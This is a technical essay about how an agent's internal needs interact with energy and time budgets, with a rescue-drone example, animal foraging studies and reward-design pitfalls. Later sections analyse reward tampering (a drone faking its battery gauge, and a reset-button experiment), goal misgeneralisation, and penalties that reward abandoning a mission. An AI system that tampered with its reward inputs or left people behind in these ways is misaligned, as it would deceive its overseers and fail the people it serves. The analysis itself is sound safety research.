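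There is no direct evidence that the richer mechanisms beat plain rules. Cos and colleagues measured how closely their agent's choices resembled two simple rules, but not how well those rules would have performed. The 2026 workshop paper *Testing Behavioral Theories of Motivation in Atari Agents* proposes to build several theories of motivation into the same kind of learner and compare how the agents explore and respond to cues. This could show which theories make a practical difference, but according to its abstract, full results are not yet available and better game scores are not the aim.

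Until someone runs such a comparison on a robot, a sensible arrangement is to let needs compete only while the drone has more charge than the flight home requires. Below that level the plain rule applies, so a badly chosen weight can make the drone miss some photographs but can't keep it from getting home.

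## Remaining energy and remaining time as one budget

A drone with more charge than it needs for the flight home can use the surplus on its mission, but only while the mission lasts. It also can't use any remaining mission time once its battery is empty. An ideal agent would judge each action by what it could still do with the charge and time left afterward.

### Working back from the last step

The calculation starts at the end of the mission, when there is nothing left to decide. Let V(x, e, n) be the most reward the drone can expect from cell x with e units of energy and n steps left. With no steps left, a designer might set the value to 0 at the dock and −100 anywhere else, to count a stranded drone as a loss. For every earlier step:

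V(x, e, n) = max E(r + V(x′, e − c, n − 1))

Here c is the energy an action uses and x′ is the cell it leads to. E averages over the possible outcomes, and "max" picks the best action. Each value on the right is for one fewer remaining step, so a program can compute the values for one step left, then for two, and so on back to take-off. The sum stays finite without a discount factor because the mission ends.

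In a small example, a drone moves on a grid of three cells in a row: the dock, street A and street B. Moving one cell uses 2 units of energy and hovering for one step uses 1. Each step of hovering earns 1 point over A and 4 points over B, and landing ends the mission. With one step left, a drone over A has to fly home, so its value is 0. With two steps left and at least 3 units of energy, it can hover once before flying home, for a value of 1. A drone over B needs two steps and 4 units to get home, so it can hover there only if it has at least three steps and 5 units. The same reasoning gives the following values for a drone over A.

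| Energy left | 2 steps left | 3 steps left | 4 steps left | 5 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 units | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 units | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 units | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

With 8 units and five steps, the drone flies to B, hovers twice and flies home, landing with nothing left. With 7 units and four steps, it has time and energy for only one step over B. Adding just a unit of energy or just a step would then gain nothing, but adding both would double the value from 4 to 8.

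A signal that adds the two readings, as Shan and colleagues' does, can't capture this. If one unit of energy has the same weight as one step, the signal is the same for a drone with 8 units and three steps, 7 units and four steps, or 6 units and five steps. But the drone should fly to B only when it has 7 units and four steps, and hover over A in the other two cases.

For the flood drone, with 400 cells, 100 levels of charge and 100 steps, the recursion computes 4 million values, which is easy for a laptop. However, it needs as input what every action will earn and use. An agent without that information has to learn the values from experience.

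### Real deadlines and training cut-offs

If a mission really ends at a fixed time, a learning agent needs the time left as an input, as with the street that the flood drone couldn't reach in time. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a small game. The agent earns nothing while it stays put. It can jump into a trap for 1 point, but then loses 1 point on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent that can't tell the time does best by never jumping.

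Time left also changes how much risk is worth taking. In another of their games, a car sits in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it up one place half the time. Overtaking works 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. Suppose the car is one place from the exit, and a failed attempt that doesn't cause a crash leaves it where it is. With one step left, it should overtake, which succeeds 80% of the time against 50% for waiting. With two steps left, it should wait first, because it can still overtake on the last step. That plan succeeds 90% of the time, against 88% for overtaking first. Agents that saw the time left learned to adjust in this way. Agents that couldn't see it settled on various fixed habits, depending on how training had started.

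Training programs often stop a run after a set number of steps for a different reason, which is to restart the agent somewhere new and give it more varied experience. A drone that will patrol a fence indefinitely might train in runs of 50 steps. The cut-off isn't part of its job, so its last update should still include the value of the next state, V(s′). The target for that update, which the agent compares with its old estimate, depends on why the run ended:

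real deadline: target = r

training cut-off: target = r + γV(s′)

If the designer treats the cut-off as a deadline, the drone undervalues future rewards. For example, if it earns 1 point a step and γ is 0.98, the true value is 50, but if one update in every 50 leaves out future rewards, the estimate settles at about 25. If the designer instead treats a real deadline as a cut-off, the drone counts rewards it will never collect. On the last step of a real mission, it might skip a photograph to move towards a better street.

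A designer can also use the right target for a deadline but leave the remaining time out of the agent's inputs. Pardo and colleagues tested this on a grid with goals worth 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 per move and only three steps per run. The agent always headed for the closest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. It couldn't distinguish a cell visited with two steps left from the same cell with none left, so high ratings near a goal spread to cells too far away to reach it in time. By their formula, a cell four moves from the larger goal gets a rating of about 12, although no agent can get there in three steps. An agent that received the remaining time as an input stayed put when both goals were out of reach.

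On 19 simulated control tasks, adding the time left to the inputs made a standard learning algorithm perform markedly better and more stably. The gain was largest when future rewards were not discounted, where the version without this input often failed to learn at all. In one task, a one-legged hopping robot earned reward for distance. When its inputs included the time left in a 300-step run, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gains distance at the finish but is a poor habit for a robot that has to keep going. With cut-offs handled correctly, a robot trained in runs of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

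In Shan and colleagues' equations, the elapsed-time part of the signal treats the 800-step limit as a real deadline. But the error formula, as printed, adds the value of the next cell at every step, including the last, as if the limit were only a training cut-off.

Pardo and colleagues note that agents without a clock often do reasonably well, for example when something else they observe changes with time. A drone's battery level is one such clue, though a headwind can drain the battery faster than usual. An agent can use elapsed time instead of time left only if every mission has the same length.

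### Reserves at nightfall

A small bird in winter has to store enough energy by nightfall each day to survive until morning. The biologists Alasdair Houston and John McNamara analysed such problems with the same backward recursion. The final value is 1 if the bird's reserves are large enough at nightfall and 0 if they aren't, so the value at any earlier time is the bird's chance of surviving the night.

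Suppose the bird has five feeding steps left. A safe option always gives 1 unit of food, and a gamble gives 0 or 2 with equal chances, so both average 5 units over the five steps. If the bird needs 4 units, choosing the safe option every time guarantees enough food, while gambling every time has an 81% chance of providing enough, since the bird must win at least two gambles. If it needs 7, the safe option can't provide enough, but gambling every time has a 19% chance, since the bird must win at least four.

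The biologist David Stephens turned this into the *energy budget rule*. An animal whose average intake will meet its need should avoid risk, and one whose average intake will fall short should seek it. When many small meals add up, the chance of falling short depends on one number:

z = (need − average total)/standard deviation of the total

The lower z is, the safer the animal. A smaller spread lowers z when the need is below the average, because z is then negative, and a larger spread lowers it when the need is above the average and z is positive.

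If the bird reapplies the rule at every step, it gambles while it needs more units than it has steps left and switches to the safe option as soon as it doesn't. This raises its chance of surviving from 19% to 37.5%, the highest any plan can achieve.

The rule doesn't help at the extremes, where the bird's choice no longer affects its survival. This happens if the bird needs 11 units, which neither option can provide, or if it already has enough. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes an argument by Lim and colleagues that biologists often misuse the rule by sorting animals into two groups, when the best attitude to risk changes gradually and returns to indifference at very low and very high budgets.

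Caraco and colleagues gave yellow-eyed juncos, small songbirds, a choice between a feeder with a steady number of seeds and one with a varying number but the same average. Birds taking in plenty of energy preferred the steady feeder, and birds running short preferred the variable one. *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard* calls this experiment the first empirical evidence that birds take variability into account when they forage.

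Later tests have supported the rule less well. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* reports that an extensive literature, including reviews of the field, offers only weak support. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats spent less time in patches with variable rewards than in patches with steady ones when travel between patches was short, but equal time in both when travel was long and food was therefore harder to get. The rule predicts a shift in this direction, but the rats never came to prefer the variable patches.

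One possible reason for the weak results is that the rule applies only to an animal facing a shortfall it can't make up before a deadline. A laboratory rat that is merely hungry may not be in that position. The doubts about animals matter less to an engineer, because the arithmetic still holds for a machine that has to reach a fixed total in a fixed time. Without such a total, the arithmetic gives no reason to gamble, so a drone that earns 10 points per photograph, with no minimum to reach, should be indifferent between two plans with the same average.

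Biologists also use "risk" to mean danger, such as the chance that a predator catches a bird while it feeds. The review *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* explains that animals with low reserves should be bolder, because they would starve if they hid. Bold animals usually find food, rebuild their reserves and become cautious again. This may not happen when two animals benefit from feeding together. In one model, the hungrier animal stays hungrier even though it always leaves the refuge first and returns last.

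### Exploration and risk

Shan and colleagues' gate lowers the temperature as need grows, which reduces exploration. This is different from avoiding risk. An agent explores when it tries an option to learn what reward it gives. It takes a risk when it accepts a spread of possible outcomes, even if it knows the odds exactly. The bird's gamble involves risk but no exploration, because the bird learns nothing about the next try from losing once.

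Both options in that gamble have an average reward of 1, so they have equal values in a table of average rewards, and softmax picks each half the time at any temperature. To follow the energy budget rule, the agent would have to rate each option by its chance of meeting the need, so its inputs would have to include the remaining need and the time left.

Exploration depends on time differently, because information is useful only if there is time to act on it. Suppose a drone knows that one street gives 1 point per step. An untried street gives either 0 or 2 points on every step, with equal probability, and one visit reveals which. With five steps left, the drone scores 5 by staying on the known street. If it tries the other street first, it scores 10 if that street gives 2 points per step. If that street gives 0, the drone switches back and scores 4, so the average is 7. With one step left,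 both choices average 1 point, so exploring has no advantage. In this case, it makes sense for the gate to reduce exploration as time runs out.

It stops being right when the drone has to reach a fixed total. The table uses the same two streets, with five steps left.

| Points needed | Chance of success on the known street | Chance of success trying the new street first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
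| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 7 | 0% | 50% |

Exploring is harmless when the need is low, harmful as the need rises, and the only option left when the need is extreme. A gate that always reduces exploration is therefore wrong for a drone that can't reach any dock it knows of. That drone should be looking for a dock it doesn't know, or for a safe roof to land on.

### A limit on average energy

Another approach leaves the reward alone and puts a limit on energy. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent earns as much reward as it can while keeping the average of some cost, such as the power it draws, at or below a limit d. The usual way to train it is to give that cost a price, λ. The agent learns from its reward minus λ times the power it uses, and after each batch of experience the program adjusts the price:

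new λ = λ + η × (average power used − d)

The constant η sets how fast the price moves, and the price can't fall below zero. If the limit is 1,000 watts, the agent averages 1,200 and η is 0.001, the price rises by 0.2. It keeps rising while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent uses less than the limit.

In *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Tao and Liu (2026) tested this on three simulated underwater vehicles, one of which can also fly. Each vehicle had four tasks: holding a position and following a figure of eight, a circle and a spiral. They compared the learned penalty with a controller trained on the task reward alone and with one trained on that reward plus a fixed-weight bonus for small motor commands. Three of the twelve combinations of vehicle and task show the range of results.

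| Vehicle and task | Task reward only | Fixed weight | Learned price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying vehicle, spiral | 2,378 W, 99% success | 2,105 W, 97% success | 834 W, 100% success |
| Flying vehicle, holding position | 1,908 W, 71% success | 2,029 W, 18% success | 751 W, 56% success |
| Eight-thruster vehicle, figure of eight | 1,893 W, 100% success | 2,165 W, 100% success | 1,448 W, 100% success |

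The learned weight led to the lowest power use in all twelve combinations, between 14% and 65% below the task-only controller. The fixed weight led to higher power use than the task-only controller in six of them. When the flying vehicle had to hold its position, the tight limit took away some of the thrust it needed for corrections, and its success rate fell from 71% to 56%.

The comparison changes two things at once, which makes it harder to interpret. The fixed-weight controller was rewarded for small commands, not for drawing less power, and Wang and colleagues used a single weight chosen in advance. A fixed penalty on actual power might have done much better. If its weight happened to equal the final learned weight, the same behaviour would be best under both. Wang and colleagues accept that their method changes how a designer picks a trade-off, not which trade-offs are possible. They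 also don't report the limit they set in each case, so a reader can't check how closely the vehicles kept to it.

This approach still has a practical advantage, because a designer can state a limit in watts and let training find the penalty for energy use. With Shan and colleagues' gate, the designer can't tell from the weight of 0.6 how much energy the agent will use.

But the learned weight on energy use is not a motivational signal, because it stops changing when training ends and the vehicles' inputs don't include battery charge. A nearly flat vehicle therefore behaves like a fully charged one. In the three-cell example, the right weight depends on how much energy and time the drone has left. With 7 units left, one more unit is worth 4 points with five steps to go, but nothing with four. Wang and colleagues leave adjusting the limit during a mission for future work.

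### A guarantee of reaching the charger

A limit on average energy use also allows some flights to run out of power. Suppose a battery holds 100 units, and a flight needs 60 units 95% of the time and 110 otherwise. The average is 62.5 units, which is below a limit of 70, but the battery still runs out before the drone gets home on one flight in twenty.

A designer can instead limit the probability of running out of power. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a robot that delivers mail to eight offices and recharges at a ninth. One requirement is that the probability of running out of power at each position away from the charger stays below 0.5, given a starting charge of 20 and a charging step of 4. This limit is lenient for a real robot.

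The strictest option requires that the robot always be able to get back. In *Optimizing Age of Trust and Throughput in Multi-Hop UAV-Aided IoT Networks* (2025), a drone returns to base once its charge drops below the energy needed to reach its next stop and fly home from there, so the threshold depends on the next stop.

A planning method called eware extends this to whole flight paths. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) describes candidate paths that each follow the mission for a while and then lead back to the charger. The robot adopts a new path only if its energy would stay above a reserve all the way. Suppose a robot is 12 cells from its charger with 30 units of energy, moving one cell uses 1 unit and the reserve is 10. Going 5 cells further out and then back to the charger would use 22 units and leave 8, so the robot rejects that path. Going only 3 cells further before returning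 would use 18 and leave 12, so it accepts that one. If no later path passes the test, the robot finishes its current path, which ends at the charger.

Several robots may share a charger, and the charger may be moving. In *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025), the program first checks that the robots' return times are far enough apart, and only then checks their energy. The method's guarantee depends on two assumptions: that the predicted energy use is either right or too high, and that a robot that reaches the charger can land on it.

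A guarantee and a price can also work together, each covering part of the energy. Kakarla and Mahendran (2026), in *FLoRa*, do this for a simulated drone that collects readings from radio sensors on the ground. The sensors sleep much of the time to save power, so the drone has to decide how often to call a silent sensor before moving on. A reading is worth the number of seconds left before a deadline. The energy for flying has a hard limit, while the energy for hovering has only an average limit, enforced by a price λ. The best rule is to keep calling as long as:

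chance of a reply ≥ t(1 + λh)/T

Here t is the length of a call in seconds, h is the power used to hover and T is the time the drone expects to have left when it arrives at the sensor. The rule combines the value of energy and the time left in one threshold, so the drone gives up sooner when energy is more valuable or less time is left.

Suppose a sensor has a 50% chance of being awake for the whole mission and, if awake, answers 90% of calls. Each unanswered call makes it more likely that the sensor is asleep, so the chance of a reply falls from 45% on the first call to 8% on the second and 0.9% on the third. If each call takes 2 seconds, 300 seconds remain and energy use is given no weight, the drone calls only when the chance of a reply is above 0.7%, so it calls up to three times. At the highest weight the method allows for energy, each call counts as 4 seconds, the threshold rises to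 1.3% and the drone stops after two calls. With 100 seconds left, it stops after two calls whatever the weight.

Kakarla and Mahendran tested batteries of 321 to 3,852 kilojoules, and their method scored higher than every other method they tested. In the larger of two simulated areas, with 642 kilojoules, several of the other methods collected nothing because their drones had to hover directly above the sensors, and even the nearest sensor was too far for a round trip. Kakarla and Mahendran's drone hovered at the edge of radio range instead and reached one sensor. They report that the method's simplifications, including the average limit, lowered the score by no more than 2.99%.

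An average limit is acceptable for hovering here because the overruns are small. At 168 watts, hovering for a 2-second call uses about a third of a kilojoule. A drone that made 30 more calls than expected would use an extra 10 kilojoules, less than 1% of the 1,605-kilojoule battery used to visit about ten sensors. The drone would need only a small reserve to cover that, but it does need one because the average limit doesn't provide it.

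## When a changing need becomes a changed goal

A drone that keeps searching at 80% charge and heads home at 20% may have the same goal throughout. Suppose its designer awards 10 points for each photograph of a stranded person and subtracts 100 if the mission ends anywhere but at a dock. This scoring rule stays the same as the battery drains, but the best action changes, because a detour that is safe at 80% could leave the drone unable to reach a dock at 20%.

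This is still true if the designer cares about the battery for its own sake. Suppose the rule subtracts a penalty from the points for photographs, equal to the squared charge deficit divided by 100. A detour that earns one photograph and uses 10 points of charge adds 1 point to the penalty if the battery starts at its set point, and 11 points if the deficit is already 50. The drone should take the detour in the first case and refuse it in the second. The designer could have written down both choices before take-off, because the rule is a fixed preference over combinations of outcomes and internal states.

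Goal drift is a lasting change in what the agent pursues. The agent then chooses differently even when its charge, remaining time and surroundings are the same as before. If a drone came back from a month of low-battery flights and then sat on its dock with a full battery while people waited on nearby roofs, its current need for charge couldn't explain the change.

### Restoring the battery and the clock

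An operator can test whether need has a lasting effect on a drone's behaviour. Before the low-battery flights, with the drone's battery full and its clock at zero, the operator records which moves it picks from several positions. After the flights, the operator recharges the drone, resets its clock, switches learning off and puts it back in the same positions. If it picks the same moves as before, need affected its behaviour only while the need lasted.

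If it doesn't, need may still not be the cause, because any drone that keeps learning will change some of its moves. The operator therefore needs a second drone that flies the same missions on a battery kept nearly full. Softmax choices also vary by chance. If each drone makes 100 choices and one goes right 73% of the time, the other has to differ by about 12 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

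A lasting change in behavior can also come from a new belief. If a drone learns while its battery is low that a street is empty, it will avoid that street on a full battery too, even though its goal is still to find people. To check whether the goal has changed, the operator can offer the fully charged drone a choice between two outcomes it already knows, such as photographing a person in view and visiting a charger it doesn't need. Choosing the charger is much better evidence of a new goal than avoiding a street.

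Some cases are harder to judge. An old battery may hold only 70% of its original energy when the gauge reads full, so a drone that turns back early may be responding correctly because the operator has not restored its original energy supply. Habits are also hard to judge. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* describes crickets that went without water for three days and then learned to associate an odour with water in four trials. Once they had drunk their fill, they no longer preferred the odour. After extended training, however, they kept responding to it even when they were no longer thirsty. The same need can therefore produce a temporary or a lasting response, depending on the amount of training.

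Other animals clearly pass the test. In *Associative learning and locust feeding*, White trained locusts to associate odours with foods that lacked either protein or carbohydrate. Their later response depended on whether they were short of protein at the time. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, changing only the animals' energy state produced apparently irrational choices, and keeping that state equal removed them.

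The test detects only change. A drone that preferred charging to photographs from its first flight would pass, because its baseline was already wrong.

### From a passing need to a lasting value

The argument that need can cause drift has four premises:

1. Need affects what the agent learns.
2. Need varies.
3. The resulting updates persist.
4. The learned values guide the agent's actions after the need has passed.

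If all four are true, the agent will sometimes act on values that an earlier need altered. A designer can try to make any of them false.

The first premise is false for a gate that acts only on choice, because such a gate does not alter the updates themselves, although it still affects which streets the drone learns about. A gate on the learning rate does alter the updates, but the distortion is temporary if a street always gives the same reward.

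The second premise needs strengthening. As with the tables that Shan and colleagues used, a need-based deduction changes the order of the ratings only if need varies with the option. For a drone, it often does. If each move uses 1% of the battery, the drone always reaches a street 40 cells from its dock with at most 60% charge, so it learns a lower rating for that street. This does little harm while the drone starts from the same dock. But if the rescue service opens a new dock beside the street, the drone will arrive with a full battery and still have the rating it learned when its charge was low.

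The obvious objection to the third premise is that the drone's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can be frozen. Freezing them prevents new changes in flight but also preserves any distortion from training. If the drone keeps learning, further visits can correct the low rating, but that rating may keep the drone from ever making them.

The objection to the fourth premise is that an agent can take its internal state as an input, so that what it learns at 30% charge doesn't change its ratings at 100%. This works less reliably in a neural network than in a table, because the network uses many of the same weights at both charge levels, so training at 30% can also shift its ratings at 100%.

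Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the agent's values have changed. To show that its goal has changed, the argument also needs a premise about when a distorted value counts as a new goal. It seems better to count one only if ordinary experience at full charge would not correct it. A drone does act on its ratings without consulting the reward rule when it chooses, but treating every distorted value as a new goal for that reason would make every mistaken estimate a new goal. If the drone returns to the avoided street after taking a few photographs there, it had been mistaken about where people were. If it keeps choosing an unneeded charger over a person in view, however often it experiences both results, its behavior is better described as drift.

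### Starlings and locusts remember their hunger

Animals show the lasting effect expected from the first four premises. In state-dependent learned valuation, an animal keeps preferring an option because it met that option while in need. In *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, twelve wild-caught starlings learned to peck two coloured keys in separate sessions, one while hungry and the other after they had eaten. The keys gave identical food, and the birds had the same number of rewarded trials with each. When they could choose between the keys, they significantly preferred the one they had learned while hungry.

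Pompilio and Kacelnik measured the strength of this preference by lengthening the delay before the favoured key delivered food. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) reviews the experiment. The key from the well-fed sessions always delivered food after 10 seconds, while the key from the hungry sessions took 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment. The birds strongly preferred the hungry-session key when the delays were equal, and the preference weakened as its delay grew. At 17.5 seconds they were indifferent, so having met the key while hungry made up for a 75% longer wait. The birds had learned the delays accurately, and how hungry they were when choosing made no difference.

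Locusts behave similarly. *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006) reports that locusts encountered peppermint-flavoured grass when hungry and lemon-flavoured grass when less hungry, and later preferred peppermint. When the researchers swapped the flavours, the preference reversed, so the locusts were not choosing peppermint simply because they liked it. Kacelnik and colleagues report consistent results in fish and pigeons.

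Effort can have the same effect as hunger. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* describes starlings that had to make sixteen one-metre flights to reach one signal and four to reach another. The food was the same, but the starlings later preferred the signal that had taken sixteen flights. In related experiments, starlings that had only waited longer for one option did not prefer it.

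Lasting preferences can also arise without any difference in need. In another experiment that Kacelnik and colleagues review, starlings met food delays of 5 and 10 seconds in one setting and 10 and 20 seconds in another. Of the two 10-second options, they later preferred the one that had been quicker in its setting. An experimenter who finds a lasting preference therefore has to show that need caused it.

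The starlings and locusts fail the recharge test, since feeding them doesn't restore equal preferences. But they are still looking for food and have only changed how they value one source of it. Kacelnik and colleagues argue that this way of learning usually works well in nature, because food does an animal more good when it is hungry. It misleads the animal when two sources are equally good but the animal was hungrier when it used one of them.

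### The same preference in a two-option learner

A drone can learn this preference from two identical docks, Red and Blue, which each supply ten points of charge per visit. It uses the drive-reduction reward with a squared deficit, but its table has no entry for charge. By chance, it always visits Red with a deficit of 50 and Blue with a deficit of 20, so each visit to Red earns a reward of 900 and each visit to Blue earns 300. The ratings start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. For simplicity, no later reward follows a visit.

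| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per visit | 10 points | 10 points |
| Reward per visit in training | 900 | 300 |
| Rating after 20 visits to each | 791 | 264 |
| Rating after 50 more choices at a deficit of 20 | 303 | 264 |

In the last row, the drone always picks the dock with the higher rating, so all 50 visits go to Red. Red's rating falls towards 300, which is still above Blue's 264, so the drone never returns to Blue and Blue's rating is never corrected, even though the two docks are equally good. If the drone sometimes chose Blue, both ratings would approach 300 and the preference would disappear.

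The preference can also make the drone lose time, as it did the starlings. If the drone multiplies a dock's rating by 0.9 for each move needed to reach it, then immediately after training it would fly up to ten extra moves to reach Red.

Need can also produce a preference through the learning rate. Suppose the drone stores only the amount of charge and learns at a rate of 0.2 when needy and 0.05 otherwise. After ten visits to each dock, it estimates that Red supplies 8.9 points and Blue 4.0. After 100 visits, both estimates are within 0.1 of the true value of 10. Van Swieten and Bogacz also reproduced the animals' preference with an error that depends on need. Longer training at the original levels of need can help tell the mechanisms apart, because it removes a difference due only to learning speed but not one built into the reward.

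### Robots that stay by the charger

An agent may also seek charge for its own sake because it is rewarded for doing so. In *A motivational-based learning model for mobile robots*, Berto, Costa and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots to keep their energy at a set point. A preprint of the work, *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, describes robots moving around a 20-by-20 grid with four charging areas. The battery held 50 units, the set point was 30, and the robots used 0.1, 1 or 3 units per step.

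The preprint describes the reward as drive reduction, but the printed equation scores the energy level after each step. A robot earns 1 point at the set point, and loses 1 point for each unit below it or half a point for each unit above it. When every charging area supplied 3 units per step, the robot that consumed energy slowly stayed near the charging areas and topped up when its energy fell. The robot with medium consumption stayed closer or went inside, and the one with fast consumption stayed inside as long as it could.

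The robots were following their stated reward. They had no other job for charging to displace, so recharging them wouldn't bring back an earlier goal. If a designer gave this reward to a rescue drone and expected it to search for people, the designer would have specified the wrong reward.

A second version of the reward added "pleasure", a fixed bonus for being at a particular charger. When the charging rates were equal, the robot that used energy slowly spent most of its training in the area with the largest bonus, 4 points per step. The preprint interprets this as a preference for pleasure over balance. But a robot that stayed there would fill its battery and then lose 10 points per step for the excess charge, a net loss of 6. It could have earned about 1 point per step by waiting outside with its battery near its set point. The robot's reward also fell during training, so it wasn't maximizing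 reward well, but its behavior didn't show clear drift either.

The robot's inputs may have contributed, because they included only the size of the gap from the set point, not its direction. The robot therefore received the same input at 20 units, when it needed to charge, as at 40 units, when it needed to leave the charger. Adding internal state to an agent's inputs protects its values only if the inputs distinguish the conditions that matter.

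The effect of pleasure is also uncertain. The preprint reports the largest effect in robots that consume slowly, while Berto and colleagues report it particularly in robots with medium consumption, depending on the environment.

### Hungry agents that never leave the water

A designer who remembers to reward the real job can still give a need too much weight. Singh and colleagues studied this problem with an agent that has to manage hunger and thirst. *LiveTune* (2023) describes a version on a four-by-four grid, with food and water in randomly chosen corners. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. Its performance is the number of steps out of 200 on which it isn't hungry, so thirst matters only because it stops the agent from eating.

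A designer might therefore give 1 point for each step on which the agent eats, 0.6 for any other step that leaves it free of thirst, and nothing otherwise. The table compares two policies over the long run, ignoring the obstacles on the grid. One keeps drinking at the water, while the other walks to the food, eats until thirsty and goes back to drink.

| | Food 3 moves from water | Food 6 moves from water |
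|---|---|---|
| Reward per step, staying at the water | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reward per step, going back and forth | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Steps without hunger in 200, staying | 0 | 0 |
| Steps without hunger in 200, going back and forth | 106 | 68 |

The reward works when food and water are in neighbouring corners, but when they are in opposite corners, the best policy under the same reward is to stay at the water and never eat. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but the agent maximises the total, and the small rewards for not being thirsty add up. *LiveTune* reports that Booth and colleagues, in their 2023 study of reward design, often traced poor rewards in this task to wrong assumptions about the relative positions of the food and water.

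Rewarding thirst relief isn't always a mistake. Metoyer (2026) explains in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* that Singh and colleagues proposed selecting reward functions by how well agents using them perform across different environments. The best reward for learning can then differ from the designer's measure of success. In the example, giving 0.5 points for being free of thirst would still encourage drinking, and going back and forth would be the best policy at either distance by a small margin.

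Designers often find such weights by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on learning to drive. In all eight cases where the design process was described, the researchers had adjusted the rewards until the learned driving looked satisfactory. A weight chosen this way on maps with nearby food would pass every trial but fail on a map with distant food.

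### A correct reward and the wrong lesson

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent pursues something that coincided with reward in training, and keeps pursuing it skilfully when it no longer leads to reward. The best-known example comes from the video game CoinRun, where agents trained on levels that always had the coin at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end.

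A drone could make the same mistake about charging. Suppose the docks in every training district are on the roofs of shelters, where stranded people gather. The drone earns points only for photographs, but flying to docks is an easy way to find people, so it may learn to seek out docks. In a new district with docks in empty car parks, it would then fly from one dock to the next even with a full battery.

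Need did not cause this behavior, although it looks like charge-seeking. The drone may never have flown on a low battery. The recharge test would also miss the problem, because the drone already had the wrong goal when the operator recorded its baseline. To find it, the operator would have to separate docks from people before deployment, for example by training or testing on some maps with no people at the docks.

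A related mistake occurs when the reward was right only for the settings its designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training situations. In a new situation, where that evidence is weak, the agent plans cautiously. For example, if a designer chose a battery penalty for calm weather, the agent wouldn't assume that the same number reflects the designer's wishes in a storm. This method doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the intended goal.

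### Changing the gauge instead of the charge

An agent with an unmet need might also change the reading that its reward depends on, which is a form of reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between altering the reward function and altering its input. A drone that lowers its set point from 80% to 30% alters the function, while one that makes its gauge read 80% when the true charge is 30% alters the input.

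With the squared deficit, either change raises the drone's reward by 2,500 in one step. Real charging in five steps of ten points also yields 2,500, but a discount factor of 0.9 reduces that to about 2,219. Tampering therefore scores higher even for a drone already at a dock, unless the reward also counts the consequences of an empty battery. The drone still needs an action that changes the reading, and it must discover or predict what that action does.

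Metoyer tested an agent with such an action in a simulated puzzle with a key and a door. The agent earned reward for solving the puzzle and for satisfying four artificial needs: seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them, and opening or closing doors. A search program had set the strengths of these needs to values that helped agents learn. Metoyer then trained new agents with a button that set every need to zero without penalty.

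All 20 agents without the button learned to solve the puzzle, compared with only 4 of 20 with it. The average success rate over training was 0.829 without the button and 0.136 with it, below the 0.286 of agents that had only the puzzle reward. Yet the button barely increased the reward agents received from their needs, from 0.592 to 0.637 on average. That reward was capped at 0.64 per attempt, however often an agent pressed the button.

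Late in training, these agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% of an agent choosing at random, so they were not relentlessly pursuing it. A likely explanation is that one press satisfied the needs for picking up, dropping and using doors for the rest of that attempt. Picking up the key then earned nothing, so the agent lost the guidance that had helped it learn. The result is good evidence that a free reset can ruin learning, but weaker evidence that agents will choose tampering as a goal.

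Whether tampering counts as goal drift depends on what the agent was pursuing before. If a drone always acted to improve its battery reading, it may only have found a new way to do so. The recharge test could miss the tampering, because a drone that tampers only when its battery is low will behave normally on a full one. An operator would also have to test the drone on a low battery and check the charge with an independent meter attached to the battery.

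### When stopping pays

A need penalty can also give the agent a reason to end its mission. At M = 0.60, the gate that Shan and colleagues describe deducts 0.36 from each reward. If that deduction continued forever at a discount factor of 0.98, its total cost would be:

0.36/(1 − 0.98) = 18

In a mission that never ends, the deductions total 18 points under every plan, so they don't change which plan is best. But if the drone can land for a score of zero, landing avoids further deductions. The drone should then keep flying only if its future rewards are worth more than the remaining deductions, which approach 18 points in a long mission. Even a reward of 100 isn't worth continuing for if it is more than 93 steps away. Shan and colleagues' agents can't give up, so they never face this choice.

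The incentive depends on need. At M = 0.10, the deduction is 0.06 and adds up to 3, so a long search with an expected value of 10 is worth continuing. At M = 0.60, it isn't. If the drone's state includes charge and time, the drone will search again once the operator has restored both, so this isn't drift. But the drone would still leave people behind whenever its need was high, even if it had enough charge to reach them.

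Running flat can also give an agent a higher total reward, as it did for the drone stranded on a roof with a penalty on its drive at every step. Berto and colleagues' reward, as printed, has the same flaw. Suppose a fast-consuming robot has 10 units of energy left and stays inside a charger that supplies exactly the 3 units it uses per step. It would lose 20 points on every step, or 200 in total at their discount factor of 0.9. If it left the charger at once and ran flat four steps later, it would lose only about 92. The robots still learned to stay inside, so a reward can favour running flat without the agent learning to do it.

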